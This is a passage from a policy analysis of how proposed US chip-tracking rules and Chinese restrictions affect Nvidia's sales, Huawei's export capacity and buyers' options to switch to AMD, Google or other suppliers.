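| US export bans | Sales fall when Washington bans a chip and recover when it grants licences | H20 sales fell after the April 2025 ban but did not recover after the August licences |
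| Weak permitted chips | Chinese firms lose interest in the H20 and buy the stronger H200 | Demand for the H20 was strong in July 2025, and H200 sales stayed small |
| Support for domestic chipmakers | Beijing restricts foreign chips that compete with local ones, with exceptions where local supply is short | Beijing restricted both chips but let some H200s in |
| Bargaining | Beijing adds pressure before negotiations and relaxes it after a concession | The antitrust finding came before an October 2025 summit, but restrictions continued after the H200 concession |
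| Suspicion of hidden functions | Limits are strictest for sensitive work and cover any Nvidia chip that might contain the functions | Guidance was strictest for government and security work, but gaming and workstation chips still entered |

The US bans explain the first phase of the loss well, because the $4 billion drop came in a quarter that ended four days before the summons. The bans also kept Nvidia from offering Blackwell, which Chinese AI developers would presumably have wanted most. But they don't explain why H20 sales failed to return in August, when the US government was issuing licences and the Chinese government was telling firms to hold back.

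Poor performance doesn't explain that sudden stop either, because the H20 was the same chip in August as in July. Fortune judged it still ahead of anything Chinese companies could make, but said domestic chips were catching up and might soon beat whatever Nvidia could legally sell in China. The narrowing gap could have affected Beijing's decision, since China would lose less by refusing the H20 if a local substitute was nearly as good.

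Beijing's aim of supporting domestic chipmakers fits more of the evidence. It explains why official pressure continued after Nvidia's denial and extended to a different chip six months later. It also explains why Beijing might tolerate limited H200 imports, which could help Chinese developers without taking much business from local suppliers. But this explanation would fit almost any mix of restrictions and exceptions, so the good fit is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

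Bargaining probably affected the timing. China opened its antitrust investigation of Nvidia in late 2024, months before the tracking bill, so regulatory pressure on the company did not begin with fears about tracking. Trump said after the October 2025 summit that he and Xi Jinping had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell. If Beijing had been holding out for the H200, it would probably have bought many more than it did once Washington agreed to allow sales. It may instead have wanted Blackwell, or concessions outside the chip trade.

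The best evidence that Chinese officials distrusted Nvidia's chips is that they were strictest about government and security work, where a hidden tracking or disabling function would do the most damage. A policy meant only to help Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to single out those users. But governments often favour domestic suppliers for sensitive work without suspecting any particular foreign product.

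Commercial buyers seem to have been much less worried. They wanted more H20s in late July, more than two months after the tracking bill appeared, and the smuggling of controlled Nvidia chips that year supports the same conclusion. Some H200s entered China in 2026 even though they had passed through an inspection in the United States, which would worry a buyer who feared tampering. These later shipments suggest that Beijing did not consider every advanced Nvidia chip too dangerous to admit, but they don't prove that the security concern was insincere, because Beijing could have kept the chips away from sensitive work.

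Distrust of the United States as a supplier is harder to separate from the wish for domestic chips. Washington banned sales of the H20 to China in April and allowed them again in July. The risk of another ban would have justified buying local chips even if every Chinese company had believed Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a secret kill switch.

### What the missing mandate means

No US law required a tracking or disabling feature in the H20, but Nvidia argues in its 10-Q that proposals to require one were enough to hurt its business: "draft bills have impacted and may in the future negatively impact our business". It says that Beijing's public questions, which followed the proposals, discouraged customers. The proposals plausibly prompted those questions, since the Chinese regulator cited the US lawmakers.

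But Nvidia gives no dollar figure for this effect. The statement comes from a list of risks to investors, where companies have reason to mention every possible harm, and Nvidia also opposes mandates. Beijing might well have found another reason to restrict the H20 if nobody in Congress had proposed tracking. The antitrust case was already open, and American officials had spoken publicly about limiting China's access to advanced chips.

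Nvidia shipped chips without tracking and was still accused of tracking, which also weakens its argument in one respect. There is little reason to think that defeating the Chip Security Act would bring back its Chinese customers. Nvidia may already have suffered much of any commercial harm that a tracking feature would cause in China.

The episode cannot show how much a real governance feature would lower sales in other markets. Measuring that would require comparing buyers' reactions to similar chips with and without the feature, and officially, no H20 had it. A real feature might confirm buyers' fears, or ease some of them if buyers could inspect it instead of guessing.

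### How much could distrust explain?

The available figures give a rough ceiling on the H20 revenue Nvidia lost to distrust. If H20 sales had returned to $4 billion a quarter from August 2025 to January 2026, Nvidia would have earned about $8 billion. It earned about $60 million under the new licences. The difference is nearly 4 percent of the company's $215.9 billion revenue for that financial year.

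That 4 percent covers everything that kept sales down after August, including industrial policy and bargaining. Nobody has measured how much of it came from distrust of hidden functions, but if the share were a quarter, the loss from distrust would be about 1 percent of annual revenue. The 4 percent ceiling would be lower if the US licences covered too few customers to restore the old volume, and higher if customers had wanted to catch up on purchases they missed during the ban.

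The corresponding loss for the H200 was probably smaller relative to Nvidia's sales, because Washington licensed only small quantities. Nvidia lost much more from chips that the United States would not let it sell at all. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. If China still supplied 13 percent of revenue and sales elsewhere were unchanged, Chinese sales would be worth about $17 billion a quarter. That figure overstates the loss, because Nvidia was short of supply and could sell many of the same chips to other customers.

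Nvidia says that its exclusion from China has helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers, which could make them stronger elsewhere over time. Any sales Nvidia lost elsewhere as a result would not appear in its current China revenue. But the exclusion has several causes, so not all of those lost sales could be attributed to distrust of Nvidia's chips.

### Countries without a domestic chip programme

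When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, it could direct customers to Huawei and other local suppliers and help those companies grow. A country that makes no advanced AI chips, such as Indonesia, would not have that option. If it issued a similar order, its companies would have to find another foreign supplier or make do with less computing power.

China also gave up relatively little by refusing the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules. A country that can buy Blackwell or Rubin would lose much more performance by switching to Chinese chips. A customer outside China that keeps its chips at the approved site also has less to fear from a location check.

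The Chinese case shows how quickly official suspicion can override private demand. Chinese companies wanted the H20 in July, and by mid-August their government was urging them not to use it. Other governments could similarly discourage ministries, armed forces and state-owned companies from using a chip they distrust, even if they left commercial buyers alone.

Nvidia says that US licensing encourages customers in the Middle East and other regions to look at alternatives from China, Europe and Israel. Its sales figures show no sign that foreign customers broadly turned away after the summons. Customers with headquarters outside the United States provided 30 percent of revenue in the quarter to 27 July 2025, just before the Chinese accusation, and 38 percent a year later. Total revenue had also doubled, so sales to those customers rose from about $14 billion to $37 billion. Some of them were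 manufacturers that built systems for American cloud companies, so the figures don't measure foreign use directly. Booming demand could also have hidden the loss of a few wary buyers.

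## Could Huawei supply buyers outside China who reject governed chips?

Huawei could probably equip a few small government projects abroad, but it is unlikely to make enough chips to replace Nvidia for large foreign buyers before about 2030. It has been trying to export Ascend chips since 2025, but by early December 2026 no public report had confirmed a delivery to a data centre outside China.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expected Huawei to produce only about 1–2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Feith, a former White House official now at the Hudson Institute, was arguing for tighter export controls. Supporters of controls have reason to describe Huawei as weak, and Nvidia has reason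 to describe it as strong, so it helps to compare several estimates.

### Performance per chip and per rack

How far Huawei lags depends on what the buyer will use the chip for. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip.

| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (FP4) | 13.5 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 6.75 times |
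| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB a second | 4 TB a second | 2 times |
| Price | About $40,000 | About $20,000 (assumed) | – |
| Speed per dollar | – | – | About 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | – | – | None |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and FP4 is a compact number format that developers use to run models quickly. Training a large model depends heavily on calculation speed, where Nvidia is well ahead even after adjusting for price. Generating answers with a finished model often depends more on bandwidth, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. The two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar if the 950DT costs $20,000. However, Huawei recently raised its price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch's $20,000 figure leaves out that increase,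 the price is closer to $32,000 and Nvidia offers 60 percent more bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack, whereas Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips, with 64 in each of 128 racks. At Epoch's ratio, those 8,192 chips have the combined peak speed of about 1,200 B300s, which would fit in 17 Nvidia racks. Chips at opposite ends of a SuperPoD also must communicate over shared links that can become congested. Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them down.

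More racks take more space and usually more electricity. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that Nvidia's top Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's earlier CloudMatrix 384 system. A Gulf state with cheap energy could accept Huawei's lower efficiency more easily than a country already short of power.

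Huawei's published plans would not close the gap with Nvidia. It plans to double computing power with the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, and double it again with the 970 a year later. Epoch expects the 970 to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Nvidia's next chips would widen the gap to about 17.5 times by 2027, close to the seventeenfold gap that McGuire forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* from the two companies' roadmaps. Feith's testimony cites McGuire's analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

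McGuire also points out that the 950 chips have less raw processing power than their predecessor, the 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller pieces of silicon because they are less likely to contain a defect, which makes mass production cheaper.

These disadvantages make an Ascend data centre larger and more expensive to run, but a determined buyer could still build one. A ministry that wanted to run a medium-sized model for its own staff might accept the extra cost, though an AI developer competing to train the most advanced models probably could not.

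### How many chips does Huawei make?

Feith's 1–2 percent figure comes from IFP, which converted each side's expected 2026 production into an equivalent number of B300s. IFP got 6.89 million for US companies and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Huawei's range is wide because manufacturing bottlenecks cut its 2026 output in one of the underlying forecasts, while its output grows in another.

Later estimates are higher. The highest comes from US officials, who concluded that Huawei could make several million 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TrendForce, a market research firm. That assessment helped persuade Trump to allow H200 sales to China.

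| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Compared with American output |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of all US companies' output |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia's |
| US officials, December 2025 | Several million 910Cs | Not stated |
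| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's, and 6% at the extreme |

Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 output to have the processing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, and Nvidia's output to have that of 23 million. IFP counts one B300 as almost four H100s, so Huawei's total is at least 220,000 B300-equivalents, well above IFP's range. Much of the difference probably comes from the 950PR, a version of the 950 that doesn't use the scarcest type of memory. Epoch expects the 950PR to make up half of Huawei's production.

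Even if the officials' estimate is right, Huawei would still not rival Nvidia in volume. Three million 910Cs would equal about 13 percent of Nvidia's output if each counted as one H100, which is a generous assumption.

Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Advanced accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and US controls restrict its sale to China. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would soon be able to make enough processors for Huawei. But Epoch estimates that Chinese-made HBM can supply only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Many of the others use ordinary memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's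 output would reach roughly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei can fill small orders despite its tiny share of world production, but large commercial projects would take much more of its supply. Malaysia has budgeted $494 million for a national AI project that might use Huawei chips. If it spent all of that on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy fewer than 25,000, or under 2 percent of the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. McGuire mentions a plan to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates. Matching their peak speed would take nearly 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, about a sixth of its expected 2026 production.

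### What is left after Chinese demand?

Chinese customers already want more AI chips than Huawei can make, so any chip it exports is one they cannot have. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Straits Times reports that Huawei cannot produce enough to meet demand. Huawei blamed a tight supply of components when it told customers about a 60 percent price rise.

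Huawei's 950DT, the chip most useful to foreign buyers, is especially scarce. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026, although DeepSeek may take delivery over a longer period.

Beijing could still accept a shortage at home to make a foreign sale. It supports a Huawei-led campaign to export Chinese AI technology, and exporting a few thousand chips would have little effect on Chinese developers. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 production, foreign buyers would receive 150,000 chips, equal in computing power to about 0.4 percent of Nvidia's output. That would be enough for dozens of small national projects, but not for a broad move away from American suppliers.

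Other Chinese companies offer little extra supply. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own accelerators, but they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese HBM. IFP cites an estimate by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that all other Chinese designers together made half as many chips as Huawei in 2025.

Chinese technology companies have many customers in the Gulf. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, counts dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates since 2018, including cloud and self-driving research by Baidu and smart-city work by Alibaba. Much of this business involves surveillance and city services, which need far less computing than advanced AI models. The largest contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture by SenseTime, a facial recognition company. At the end of 2025, McGuire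 found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China.

Chinese companies have been using Nvidia chips abroad. Feith told senators that they rent computing in Southeast Asian data centres, and that a gap in US rules had apparently let their foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell servers. These Chinese companies would have less reason to do this if Huawei had good chips to spare for export.

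### Software

A buyer who leaves Nvidia also has to give up CUDA, the software platform that developers use to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch considers it years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and returned to Nvidia. Immature software also wastes some of the hardware's capacity. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C delivers 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although the two chips have fairly similar specifications.

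Software is a smaller obstacle for buyers who only want to run existing models. Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips but often run the finished models on domestic ones, and DeepSeek has tailored a model to Huawei's hardware. A ministry outside China could install such a model without writing much low-level code, because the developer would already have done most of that work. A university or company with years of its own CUDA programs would find it much harder to switch.

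Governments are the most likely Huawei customers. They tend to want smaller systems for a limited set of uses and are also the buyers most likely to object to foreign tracking.

### Attempts to export Ascend chips

Huawei's known attempts to sell Ascend computing abroad have produced plenty of news but no confirmed chip deliveries.

| Date | Market | Offer or plan | Outcome by early December 2026 |
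|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | A couple of thousand older chips | No completed deal |
| 2025 | South Korea | Promotion of the 950 series at an event | No known sale |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Possible deployment, with no quantity | Under consideration when announced |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips for government data centres | No known award; Egypt announced a large Nvidia-based site |
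| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910C chips for a national AI project, quantity unclear | No known decision |
| 30 November 2026 | Overseas cloud customers | Rented Ascend 950 clusters | On sale; customers and volume unknown |

Shortages hampered Huawei's first attempts. In 2025 it offered Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers only its second-best chip because it could not make enough 910Cs, according to Stan (2026), *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. Its Latin American plan was also tentative, according to the headline of Patrick (2026), *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

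Huawei made Egypt a more serious offer of 1,408 of its top 950-series chips for training models and 600 more, either the same type or the older 910B, for running them. It promised to finish within 12 months. Stan estimates that the whole order would have roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The US State Department nevertheless began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo in early September, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre built on Nvidia technology. Lee does not report a formal rejection of Huawei's bid, but the American side clearly won the larger project.

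Egypt received a competing American offer within weeks, which suggests that a government can benefit from a Huawei bid even if it never buys from Huawei. Another country could likewise threaten to buy from Huawei to bargain for a lower price or lighter tracking conditions. US companies would then keep the sale but make less profit.

Malaysia's government could become the first outside China known to choose Chinese accelerators over American ones. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* describes a system, run by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia, that would keep sensitive government data inside the country. Wang (2026) reported on 8 September in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia had not announced a supplier.

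Trump administration officials warned against buying these Huawei chips in 2025, so Malaysia would risk a dispute with Washington by choosing them. The government regards any decision as purely commercial, according to an unnamed person cited by Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. Malaysia is also interested in controlling its national data, and ITI expects "tracking-free" Chinese chips to appeal to buyers with similar concerns. But Malaysia was considering Huawei before any US tracking mandate had become law, and nobody has reported that tracking was the reason.

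Huawei's newest offer lets foreign companies try Ascend chips without importing them or building a data centre. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after its launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). But the service would do little for a government that dislikes depending on a foreign power, because Huawei would operate it and could cut off a customer's account.

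### Could small early losses grow?

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, worry more about what follows the first few lost sales than about the sales themselves. A country that installs Ascend chips has to adapt its programs and train engineers to use CANN. After paying for that, it might find it cheaper to buy from Huawei again than to return to Nvidia, even if Nvidia's chips were better. Its engineers would also find faults that Huawei could fix, which would make Ascend more attractive to the next country.

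In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Huang made only the general case for spreading American technology. The chairman, Tim Scott, was more concerned about smuggling. He said that the AI race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) compares the Egyptian bid to Huawei's rise in telecommunications from an obscure supplier to the world's largest maker of network equipment. A completed project would show other governments that Huawei can deliver, which matters more to Huawei than the revenue from 2,008 chips. Epoch describes a similar cycle in software, in which demanding users expose problems, Huawei fixes them, and the better product attracts more users.

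But that cycle depends mainly on Chinese AI labs. DeepSeek's engineers, working with 160,000 chips, would probably teach Huawei far more than an Egyptian ministry with 2,000 would. Keeping Huawei out of Egypt would therefore do little to slow CANN's improvement. Switching costs also protect Nvidia at present, because most foreign developers already use CUDA.

Huang also relies on a much more favourable view of Chinese chipmaking than most of these estimates support. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* recounts his claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States, which McGuire rejects. A chipmaker that keeps its existing customers through lock-in still needs enough chips to supply new ones.

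If Huawei exported 2,000 chips in the first year and doubled that number every year, it would need about eight years to reach 460,000 Ascend 950s a year, which would equal 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 computing output. But in a country with only one large government AI system, the first sale could decide who supplies most of the public market for years. The lock-in argument is therefore stronger for individual small countries than for Nvidia's total sales.

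### What would make the lock-in argument right?

If Huawei exported around 1 million H100-equivalents a year, it would be a serious warning that chipmakers shipping governance features could lose market share. That is about 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output and enough to supply several projects as large as the planned Emirati purchase. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its total production would only just reach that level in 2028, so exporting that much would leave nothing for customers in China.

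Huawei might be able to supply buyers outside China by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year. It could then export 1 million while keeping more than 90 percent for China. Its total 2030 output would still be only 12–18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei's first Ascend chip with vertically stacked processors, a design meant to compensate for its weaker manufacturing in the long term, is also due in 2030.

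Smuggling could bring the date forward. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output that year would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch considers this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. New US limits on chipmaking equipment, such as those in the MATCH Act, could delay the date.

Software progress is harder to forecast. Epoch sees a viable path for CANN to become competitive but gives no date. If a leading lab trained a frontier model entirely on Ascend chips, that would show that the largest weakness was gone. For foreign buyers, a more practical sign would be a customer running its own programs on Ascend without Huawei engineers on site.

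If Malaysia chooses Huawei, it may provide the first real test of lock-in. Its first order could reflect politics, a discount or a shortage of Nvidia chips. A second order, placed when Nvidia had better chips available at a similar price, would be much stronger evidence that Huawei's software was keeping the country from switching.

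## Would buyers move from Nvidia to AMD, Google or their own chips?

Huawei has few chips to spare, so most foreign buyers who wanted to leave Nvidia would look first at other American suppliers. The Chip Security Act would apply the same rule to exports from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, so switching to them would not avoid a governance feature. But if Nvidia adopted a feature on its own, a buyer might avoid it by ordering from AMD.

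In the earlier hypothetical market, vendor A loses 5.2 percentage points of its 80 percent share when it alone ships the feature. If vendor B, its American rival, ships it too and loses the same amount of appeal, A loses only 1.4 points.

For now, the market is closer to the single-vendor case. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Huizenga's June text of the Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to issue a final rule. If the Act became law this month, a neocloud could buy from AMD for much of 2027 without facing a similar requirement, unless AMD imposed one itself.

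US export controls have shown that buyers can't avoid a rule by switching from Nvidia to AMD if it covers both companies. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, it also restricted AMD's MI308, so Chinese customers could not replace one with the other. AMD expected to write off $800 million and Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies have since lobbied the White House together to remove or soften the defence bill's limits on chip sales to China. AMD evidently doesn't see those limits as a chance to take Nvidia's customers, although it might feel differently about location checks.

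### Which chips the Act would cover

The Act names no vendors. It relies mainly on classification 3A090, which is based on a chip's "total processing performance". This is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. Under the threshold that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it scores at least 4,800. The main American products score well above that, going by their makers' published speeds for 8-bit arithmetic.

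| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 20,900 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,835 | 14,700 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 36,900 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 10,400 |

Newer chips from these companies are generally even faster. Some smaller ones, such as Amazon's Inferentia2, score around 3,000, and their status depends on a second test that accounts for chip size.

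A vendor would also struggle to avoid the rules by having its chips classified under another heading. The Senate's 2025 bill, published on GovInfo, listed export classifications 3A090 and 4A090, along with two numbers ending in ".z", a suffix for products that BIS classifies under another heading but that perform like AI chips. Huizenga's text adds encryption products that perform like AI chips and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar".

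### Renting instead of buying

Renting out time on a chip, as Google and Amazon do, is different from exporting it. The June text uses the definition of "export" in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which centres on shipping or transmitting an item out of the country. When a company in Jakarta rents TPUs in Oregon, Google doesn't ship the chips abroad.

However, if Google sends TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore, the shipment is an export even though Google sells nothing. The same is true of Nvidia chips that Google sends there. A chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia can also fall under the Act, because the foreign direct product rule brings it within US jurisdiction and the Act covers re-exports.

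Congress may tighten the rules on renting chips. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled chips over a network, eeNews Europe reported. The bill suggests that existing controls don't clearly cover rental. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the Chip Security Act's companion bills, also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centres.

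A foreign buyer outside China could avoid having a tracked chip in its own building by renting from an American cloud company. But it would give up all control of the hardware, which a ministry worried about American power would probably like even less. Renting is more realistic for commercial customers who mainly want to avoid paperwork.

If foreign customers did switch to renting, Nvidia might still sell the chips to cloud companies. Suppose the customers cancel orders for 1,000 Nvidia chips and rent the same capacity from American clouds. If the cloud companies supply 70 percent of it with Nvidia chips and the rest with their own, Nvidia loses the equivalent of 300 chips. The cloud companies gain the most, and Google and Amazon gain twice because they also make accelerators.

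### The rivals' current size

Estimates of Nvidia's lead depend on whether they count chips or computing power. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* measures shipments in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak 8-bit speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) counts chips, and its forecast growth rates also imply figures for 2026.

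| Maker | Computing power, late 2025 | Units, 2026 (implied) | Units, 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5% | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 22% | 22% | 31% |
| Other custom chips | 5% (Amazon only) | 24% | 28% |
| AMD (for units, all non-Nvidia GPUs) | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Huawei | 3% | Not separate | Not separate |

The first column can't be compared directly with the others, because an average Nvidia chip does more work than many custom ones. The computing figures are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same measure, says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction and describes those for Amazon as the least certain.

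Google is growing fastest. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power rose more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google was moving to more powerful TPUs. That is about a third of what Nvidia ships in an average quarter, based on Epoch's forecast of 23 million H100-equivalents for the year.

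DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's unit share to fall by about 14 percentage points in one year, even as its shipments grow by 18 percent. It attributes the drop to cloud companies building more of their own chips and does not mention tracking. If the Act takes effect at the end of 2027, critics could easily blame it for share losses that would have happened without it.

Google also now supplies some of its TPUs to other companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy them and Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them, while Anthropic disclosed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. All three customers are American, however, and a foreign neocloud that wants to own its accelerators still has fewer choices than Google's output suggests. AMD is the most obvious one.

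### Unequal costs under an equal law

Even if every vendor has to meet the same requirement, some are better prepared. Nvidia already has attestation functions in its chips and a location tool in use. Google tracks its TPUs and other chips in its data centres, according to sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). AMD and Intel would probably have more to build. They have sold server processors with attestation for years, but proving what software a processor is running does not establish where an accelerator is.

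Fixed costs would hurt small vendors most. If each vendor had to run its own worldwide network of landmark servers, which IAPS estimates would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, vendors that sell fewer chips would pay far more per chip.

| Vendor | Chips a year | Network cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, at its implied 2026 volume | 7.7 million | $0.30–$1.60 |
| All other GPU makers combined | 840,000 | $3–$15 |
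| Hypothetical start-up | 10,000 | $250–$1,250 |

The calculation spreads the cost over all shipments, so the cost per exported chip would be higher. The start-up might also pay up to $1 million for firmware, or another $100 a chip. Together, these costs could add nearly 7 percent to the cost of a $20,000 accelerator, while the increase for Nvidia would be negligible. A shared server network would remove most of the difference. Letting small vendors rely on audits would too, because audits cost little when there are few sites to visit.

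Makers that keep their chips in their own data centres would have a clear advantage. Google and Amazon could probably declare that all their chips are accounted for, an option in the June text, using inventory records they already keep. Oracle could do the same for TPUs it bought and ran itself.

But the advantage goes to the company that operates the chips, whoever designed them. Microsoft could make the same declaration for Nvidia chips in its overseas data centres, so the Act would give it no reason to prefer its own chips. The five largest US cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most of Nvidia's market is therefore made up of customers that can use the easiest form of compliance, at least for the chips they run themselves.

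The law could treat vendors less equally in practice, because the department may set different requirements for different parties. It could ask for timed checks from a vendor whose chips smugglers often steal while accepting audits from one whose chips they ignore. Nvidia's products are the most popular with smugglers, so Nvidia could face stricter conditions than AMD, which would restore some of buyers' incentive to switch.

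### The cost of moving

A buyer who leaves Nvidia for AMD has to replace CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, with AMD's ROCm. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also have their own platforms. Programs written in a popular framework such as PyTorch may need only modest changes, since the framework handles much of the communication with the hardware. Programs that rely on hand-tuned CUDA code need far more work, and engineers then have to test whether the new version is as fast and accurate.

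Large buyers can absorb the cost of switching more easily. Suppose that moving a buyer's software takes 20 engineers one year and costs $10 million. For a customer buying 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, that is 2.5 percent of the $400 million hardware bill. For a university buying 200, the move would cost more than the chips, which would total $8 million.

Neoclouds face a further problem because their tenants choose the software. A neocloud could install AMD chips to avoid Nvidia's tracking, but its customers might still want CUDA, and it would then have to offer them a discount or help them move their software to AMD. A government that runs a few models for its own staff is freer to switch, much as it would be with Huawei.

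The biggest AI companies have shown that moving is possible. Most AMD accelerators went to Meta and Microsoft, according to 2024 estimates used by Epoch AI (2026), and Anthropic has committed to using TPUs on a vast scale. These companies can afford to support several kinds of chip and have good reasons to, including price and bargaining power. Their purchases are weak evidence of how many smaller foreign buyers would make the same effort to avoid a location check.

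Designing their own chips is even less practical for most buyers. A company needs a specialist team, several years and enough demand to justify a production run. Google and Amazon meet those requirements, but a foreign telecom operator with 5,000 accelerators does not. It might instead buy from a chip designer in Korea, Japan or Europe, if allied governments did not impose the same rule.

### Could rivals make enough chips?

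If 5 percent of Nvidia's implied 2026 volume moved elsewhere, rivals would need to supply about 385,000 more accelerators. That is 11 percent of Google's volume, but 46 percent of the combined volume of all other GPU makers. AMD could not expand that quickly without securing more manufacturing capacity and memory well in advance.

Nvidia competes with AMD, Google and Amazon for the same supplies, and all four rely heavily on TSMC to make their advanced chips. DIGITIMES lists high-bandwidth memory, circuit boards, the substrates beneath the chips and a special glass fabric among the likely bottlenecks for 2027. Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with less memory. Jon Peddie Research (2026) summarises the industry's third quarter with the phrase "memory sets the pace", and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

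Google hopes to make up to 15 million AI chips by 2028, according to *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (TechSpot, 2026). An analyst cited in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) thinks this could force Google to use Intel's factories as well. Production on that scale would make Google a much stronger alternative to Nvidia, especially if it began selling TPUs widely to foreign companies.

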